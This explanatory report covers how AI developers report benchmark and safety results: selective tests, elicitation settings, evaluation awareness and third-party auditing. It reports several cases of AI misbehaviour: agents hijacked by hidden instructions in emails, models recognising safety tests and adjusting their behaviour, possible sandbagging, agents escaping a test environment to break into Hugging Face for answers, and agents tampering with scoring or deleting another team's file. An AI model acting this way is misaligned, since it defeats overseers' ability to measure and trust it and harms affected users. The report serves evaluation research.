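How suspicious a missing test is depends partly on how often developers report the same tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four Chinese companies. They read the announcements and recorded every benchmark by hand, finding 231 in all. Of the 139 releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark.

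Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most common, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

The 63.2% figure makes comparison look harder than it is, because it counts a benchmark that one company used the same as one that every company used. Suppose each of the 11 developers reported the same ten tests plus ten of its own. Of the 120 tests, 110 (92%) would be reported by only one developer, yet half of the results in each developer's table could be compared with everyone else's. The low share of releases that report AIME 2025 is better evidence that comparison is difficult, since a shared core of tests would appear in far more than half of the releases.

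Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a reasoning test, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An evaluator should therefore list tests by name, not by the ability a developer says they measure, because otherwise a relabelled test will look as if one test was dropped and another added.

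In 36 cases, a developer evaluated its own model on a benchmark it had created or helped create. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. A developer may need a new test because no existing one covers a new ability, but it also gets to choose the questions. Such a test is more useful if outsiders can run it on rival models.

The study covers only announcements, so a test it counts as absent may appear in the model's system card. It covers one year, so it can't show what developers dropped from one year to the next. It also can't show why they chose their tests. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. Their data fit that conclusion, but the list of benchmarks would also be fragmented if developers were building different products and picking suitable tests for each.

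### Missing safety results

None of the 231 benchmarks covered safety problems such as bias or prompt injection. Developers tend to put safety results in system cards, if they publish them at all.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

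The count combines several years of releases, so 3.6% may be a poor guide to what these companies do with their best models now. It also doesn't show that they skipped the tests, because they could have run them privately. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that didn't mention safety evaluations, *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, said the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before the release. It added that DeepSeek might have kept the results to itself, which would also explain the omission.

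Chinese models undergo some outside testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of the results, so customers usually can't tell which models are risky.

Outside testers sometimes measure what a developer leaves out. Z.ai published no results for its GLM-5.2 model on agent security, which is how well a model resists attacks while it carries out tasks for a user. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and counted how often they hijacked the model. The US government has an interest in how Chinese models like GLM-5.2 compare with American ones, so a second tester would be welcome. The attacks were public, which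 makes the test easier to repeat.

### When no independent score exists

Most combinations of model and benchmark have at most one reported score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compiled 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions by researchers. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

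Benchmark results often come from someone other than the developer. Results that came only from developers were most common on benchmarks for agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure may be low partly because developers publish so few safety scores.

When several parties reported on the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. But among 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had used the same metric, 51.9% differed by that much. Both figures come from the same database, so a defender of the developers could quote the first and a critic the second. Some of the differences must be chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for random error. Others may come from different run settings, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test.

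Developers' own results were the worst documented. For 180 pairs with results from both developers and third parties, the third parties had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. The zero may partly reflect how the database collects information, since software can easily miss a setting in a footnote. Even so, an evaluator who finds two different scores will often lack the information to explain the difference. Reuel and colleagues also checked how much of the documentation they wanted was available for each benchmark, such as its purpose and known limitations, and found a median of 10.7%.

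### Correct scores and selective ones

Comparing the lists of tests that developers report is useful only if they didn't make up the scores. The research group Epoch AI checked reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by running the test itself on one model from each of eight developers. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. The table shows the other seven models, which newer models have since overtaken.

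| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |

None of the differences, including Mistral's, was statistically significant. But for any one model, Epoch AI's method would have detected only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more. The method also counted chance variation in which questions the test includes as a source of error, although both sides used the same questions. A stricter comparison would remove that variation.

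Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If chance alone decided which score was higher, at least six of the seven differences would favor the same side about one time in eight. Developers may therefore overstate their scores slightly, but there is no sign that they invent results. Chan similarly wrote in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct".

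This evidence comes from one popular test that anyone can run, which is where a false score would be easiest to catch. Epoch AI also has a financial history with OpenAI, one of the developers, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created, and that the two did not make this public until OpenAI announced its o3 model. However, Epoch AI has published the numbers behind its comparison, so readers can check its conclusion. If the published scores are roughly right, a misleading release is more likely to mislead through its choice of tests than through false numbers.

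Developers can also choose how to summarise a test they report. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five steps in making a biological weapon. As Chan describes the results, experts did better with GPT-4 on all five steps and students on three. OpenAI treated the steps as five separate tests, so it required stronger evidence for each, which is a standard way to avoid false alarms. It reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the steps belong to one task and that combining them gives a significant effect for experts. Either method can be reasonable, but the developer should choose one before it sees the results.

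### Dropping SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from software projects and runs automated tests to check whether its solution works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024. It was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, and the fourth most popular among closed models.

In February 2026, OpenAI said the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives the two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

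Together, these faults can make a high score a bad sign. Suppose 10% of the problems have tests that reject every correct solution except the one the project originally used. A model that solves every problem correctly, but in its own way, will score 90%. A model that has memorised the original solutions can score higher even if it is worse at programming, so scores near the top of the scale would reflect memorisation more than skill.

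Because OpenAI explained why it left the test out, an evaluator can check its reasons. The problems and automated tests are public, so other researchers can repeat the audit. The faults also affect every developer's models. OpenAI could still have had a commercial motive, since a company may welcome a real fault in a test on which it no longer leads, so it is worth checking where OpenAI ranked at the time and whether it started reporting a harder coding test instead.

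Developers don't always drop a test when someone finds mistakes in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the year's announcements came after this report. There was a case for continuing to use it, because chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect only about 5% of the exam. But that is enough to make small differences between high scores meaningless. A developer that keeps using such a test should mention the problem.

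### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. This practice was the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that the arena let some developers test several variants privately before a launch and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The arena's operators replied that any developer could submit variants, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also said that private testing helps developers find the version people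 like best.

Even with equal access, a developer that picks the highest of many scores will tend to pick a variant that was lucky. Every score includes some luck, because a different group of visitors would have voted differently.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. The expected error of the best score grows with the number of variants. For 27 variants it is 2.0 standard deviations, so the best score is expected to be about 20 points too high.

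| Equal variants tested | Expected error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a developer doesn't need 27 to benefit. On the arena's scale, people prefer a model with a 20-point lead in about 53% of direct comparisons. This advantage is small, but it can change the order of closely ranked models. The error shrinks as people cast more votes. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 10, the best of 27 variants would score 8 points too high on average.

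Real variants differ in quality, so testing them to find the best is sensible. Suppose their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 28 points above the average variant's true quality. On average, half of that lead will be real, so the developer will have found a better model, but its score will still be about 14 points too high.

The solution is to choose the variant using one set of votes and score it using another. CAISI did the equivalent when it tested GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 31 hijacking attacks, as a real attacker would. It picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on a different set, so luck in the first set couldn't inflate the result. On the arena, votes cast after the launch serve as the second set if the site counts them separately or if they come to outnumber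 the earlier ones.

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 quoted the arena score of an experimental chat version, not of the model that people could download. In an interview that Branford and Kraft quote, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the abilities in the table of results, even if each score was correct.

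An evaluator who sees an impressive leaderboard score should ask how many variants the developer tested, whether the released model is the one that earned the score, and whether the score includes the votes used to choose that model. If the score consists only of those votes and the developer tested about 27 variants, the score could easily be too high by twice its random error.

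## Checking the settings behind a reported score

A developer can report every test it ran and still influence each score through its choice of settings, such as the number of attempts or the amount of computing time. Generous settings can make a model look more capable in tests of useful abilities. In tests of dangerous abilities, a developer can make the model look safer through weak elicitation, which means making little effort to bring out what the model can do.

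### Generous settings in tests of ability

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much settings can affect a score. On the mathematics test AIME 2025, the larger model scored 50.4% with brief reasoning and no tools, and 97.9% with long reasoning and tools. The same change raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 5.2% to 19.0%. OpenAI published scores for all six combinations of reasoning length and tool access, so customers can look up the result for the settings closest to their own.

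Settings can also change which model comes out ahead. R&D World (2026) compiled scores for the models that Anthropic released in June 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos 5 beat the earlier Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trailed it by 0.2 points with them. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team of agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, with no setting listed. Opus is roughly level with GPT-5.5 or about four points ahead, depending on which Opus score a reader uses.

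The headline score may also come from a model that most customers can't use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, asterisks in the launch table marked tests on which the public model, Fable 5, did slightly worse than the restricted Mythos 5 because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to Opus 4.8.

Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. The reason is believable, since Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers. But if a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on the missing 23, and that range is wide enough to change the order of two close competitors.

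### Weak elicitation in tests of danger

OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long-form questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Someone who saw only the zero might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

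OpenAI reported both results. It decided to release the model partly because the retrained copy still did worse than o3 on most of the biology tests, and o3 was below the company's threshold for high risk.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later counted several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. The same essay describes a Meta model whose score on hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. The essay calls its examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the effect can be but may not be typical.

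Refusals can hide a lot of ability even when a model answers some questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two biology tests but did better than other models on those they answered. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its raw score is 28%. SecureBio also calculates scores corrected for refusals, which would be 70% in this example. The correction is imperfect because the questions a model refuses may be harder than the ones it answers.

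A score that counts refusals as failures is still useful. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, ordinary customers face the refusals, although some will find ways around them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, therefore argues that developers should publish the results of danger tests run before and after they add safeguards. The first result shows how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards fail, and the second shows what they prevent.

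### What strong elicitation involves

For strong elicitation, the tester starts by giving the model the tools a capable person would want for the task, such as a web browser or a place to run code. The tester also tries different prompts, allows plenty of time and attempts, and may have several copies of the model work together. When testing for dangerous abilities, the tester uses a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. The most expensive step is training the model further on the kind of task in the test.

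How much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on who might misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that elicitation should match the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The reviewers approved of the principle but wanted the developer to state its estimate of those resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

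A reader can look for each of these steps in the developer's report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked several companies' reports this way. According to its report, one company counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, but often allowed only one attempt at tests of self-improvement. Another company described tests of a helpful-only model but didn't mention any training for the tasks. A developer may have taken a step that its report omits, but a reader shouldn't assume so.

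Outside review of the method is better evidence than a list of steps. OpenAI showed unpublished details of its work on gpt-oss to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. METR (2024) gives another reason for outside evaluators to do their own elicitation. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and this is harder to do undetected if the evaluator tries to elicit the ability.

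Strong elicitation doesn't always raise scores much. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, and extra training improved its results only slightly. None of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone looking for flaws in public code, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network.

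Developers also have a good reason to test some models lightly. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out that full tests may be needlessly expensive for a model that is far from having the capability in question. But a weak test can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers can reduce this risk by combining an easy test with strong elicitation. If a model fails simple exercises despite good tools and plenty of attempts, the developer can reasonably skip the full tests.

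### How much evaluators have gained

The most systematic measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They limited the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each run. The table shows the usual limit for each benchmark, or the highest if it varies, next to their larger one.

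| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, are unsurprising because their limits less than doubled. HealthBench is a better example of a test on which extra computing doesn't help, since its limit rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems.

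Letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores on all five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate was 14.4 points higher for the models' best submissions than for their first ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points if they didn't.

The researchers counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. This rule is too generous for a claim about usefulness, because a customer with five different answers still has to pick one. It suits a test of hacking better, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

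Token limits can affect the conclusion of a test for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could handle eight-hour tasks, it would have had to add them under the higher limit but not under the lower one.

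The choice of agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, has had less consistent effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose software with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither product gave a significant improvement. METR thinks this may be because people usually check in on these products as they work, while its test tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering further help.

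By contrast, Epoch AI found that changing the agent software could shift scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both findings may be right, because Epoch AI reported the largest differences, while METR compared well-developed agent software.

Older results show how much the tester can matter. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Sonnet 3.6 model on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

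### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour can also be easy because the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the developer's tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The rate in real use will be 5% if the model never mistakes a real task for a test.

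In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

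These numbers probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. The tests also contained many short questions, while the real records included more long coding sessions, so models may have told some of them apart by format.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models which remark on being tested still behave much as they otherwise would. But models may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and didn't always put it into words. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore-based lab, found several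 Chinese models that recognised safety tests and adjusted their behaviour.

The wording of a question can also affect how a model responds. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the smaller gpt-oss model the same tasks in exam-style and everyday language. The exam style made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but didn't reliably make its answers more accurate. The study tested only this one small model and didn't focus on dangerous behaviour.

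Some evaluators already treat it as a serious problem when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's behaviour because the model too often mentioned being tested. That decision seems reasonable, although good behaviour in an obvious test is still some evidence. A model can also behave worse in an obvious test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

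Developers have tried to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a set of longer, less straightforward conversations that are closer to real use. It had introduced this set with ChatGPT agent. On requests for help with violent crime, all four models it compared had a perfect safety score of 1.000 on the old test. On the new one, they scored between 0.633 and 0.845, with the larger gpt-oss model at 0.817. OpenAI deliberately made the new test harder as well as more realistic, so the drop doesn't show that the models had recognised the old one.

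OpenAI researchers have also proposed starting tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues write that the tester removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. They found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced the last nine messages, so a new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier part of the conversation.

Fully realistic tests are sometimes a bad idea. A developer testing whether its model would delete a customer's files should use a simulation, even if the model may detect that it is one.

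### When identical settings are unfair

Companies build their models to work with particular tools, so testing every model under the same settings may suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran several models with the same simple agent software, then ran OpenAI's models again with Codex, the company's own product.

| Model | Common software | Codex | Developer's reported score |
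|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not applicable | 53.4% |

Claude leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points with the common software but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. Neither comparison is obviously wrong. The common setup is more relevant to a company that plans to use one agent program with whichever model is best, while the result with Codex is more relevant to a customer who will buy Codex. The smallest model, nano, scores almost 15 points lower without Codex, so the common setup would badly understate the performance a Codex user gets.

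Even the interface used to access a model can affect its score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one many testers use.

A developer that chooses its own settings can keep adjusting them until its score improves. The best solution is to publish one result with common settings and another with the developer's preferred ones. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, testers of that model faced a similar choice between trying to measure the model alone and including the refusals and substitute answers that customers would get.

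*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those abilities. A report should therefore state at least the following.

| Setting | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, which safeguards were on, and whether it could refuse |
| Questions | how many the developer used out of the total, and why it left any out |
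| Attempts | how many the model had, and whether the first, best or most common answer counted |
| Feedback | whether the model learned which answers were right |
| Computing | the limit on tokens or time, and whether scores were still rising when the model reached it |
| Tools | the tools and agent software, and whether rival models had the same ones |
| Extra training | whether the developer trained the model for this kind of task, and how much |
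| Realism | how closely the test resembled real use, and how often the model recognised it as a test |

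## Having someone else choose the test conditions

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its system. If the evaluator chooses the test conditions, the developer can't pick easy ones. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. But a report from an outside evaluator doesn't prove that the evaluator chose the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when such a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

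### Who pays and who picks the tests

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) says these conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and the recusal of testers with a conflict of interest. A tester who earns more for a good result has a reason to run an easy test. A fixed fee is better, but the tester may still hope the developer will hire it again.

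Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. This seems worth trying, since pollution auditors in an Indian experiment reported more accurately under a new system of assigning and paying them. METR accepts model access and computing resources from developers but no payment, according to idvorkin-ai-tools' *METR*, an unofficial summary. It still depends on developers somewhat, because they can refuse future access.

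A developer could also hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system, independently of the others. If the developer hires three, the system has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

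They also think auditors should set their own measures and criteria, and change the scope if problems come up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a role for outsiders that includes confirming developers' claims, adding independent methods and supplying expertise, "where appropriate". Confirming claims is useful, but a developer that picks the claims can leave out the conditions in which its system does badly.

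Cost can limit the choice of tests even if the developer doesn't. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that a responsible test involving unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Ten flaws could cost $1 million. An AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but could put other people's software at risk.

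### Access, publication and the end of the contract

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and look at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

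Companies have recently promised to let evaluators in, but access alone proves nothing about a system, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), couldn't properly test the final configuration of its safeguards. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. That may be true, but the evidence came from a test OpenAI had arranged.

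Testers may also get access too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A tester who gets access just before launch can't prevent an accident during development. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing such incidents, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover or verify them.

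The developer and the tester also need to agree on publication terms before a test starts. For its first report on the risks of AI agents inside companies, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but a company could still withhold the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion. A tester can help by stating whether the withheld evidence would change its conclusion.

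A contract should also settle who can end it. A developer that can cancel at any time and keep the results private can stop a test that is going badly without readers ever knowing it existed. The tester needs the right to publish its findings so far, or at least to announce that the work stopped early. A law or code can strengthen the tester's position. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

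A tester may not know how to measure the risk, even with a perfect contract. *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures* (Huo and Inskeep, 2026) reports that some evaluators warned NPR in September 2026 that the science lags behind what people are calling for. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports questions about how independent the field is. More independence would not solve the scientific problem. For example, a model can recognise a test regardless of whether the developer or an outsider wrote it.

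### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. The assessors will see some internal models and training processes, and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

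Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a test was too easy may not want the company to know about the conversation.

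OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. One of the critics, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him. He may hold a grudge, but he also knows how such work is done. Outsiders can still learn more through the programme than from a public chatbot. Its value will depend on whether assessors can follow up problems outside their original assignment.

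### How companies respond to outside findings

A hard test does little for safety if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of what companies did after outsiders found problems. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It counted 1,120 distinct findings in them, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

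Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

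The 86% figure may overstate the share of problems that companies left unfixed, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the tester, would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the unfixed share would be 43%. Still, a customer can't rely on a fix that nobody has documented, so an evaluator should ask the developer what it changed after each adverse finding and whether the original tester has repeated the test. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and both works recommend more formal oversight.

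### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one, run on 20 models, that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private and publish every result, so a developer can't remove a bad score.

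*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

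| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

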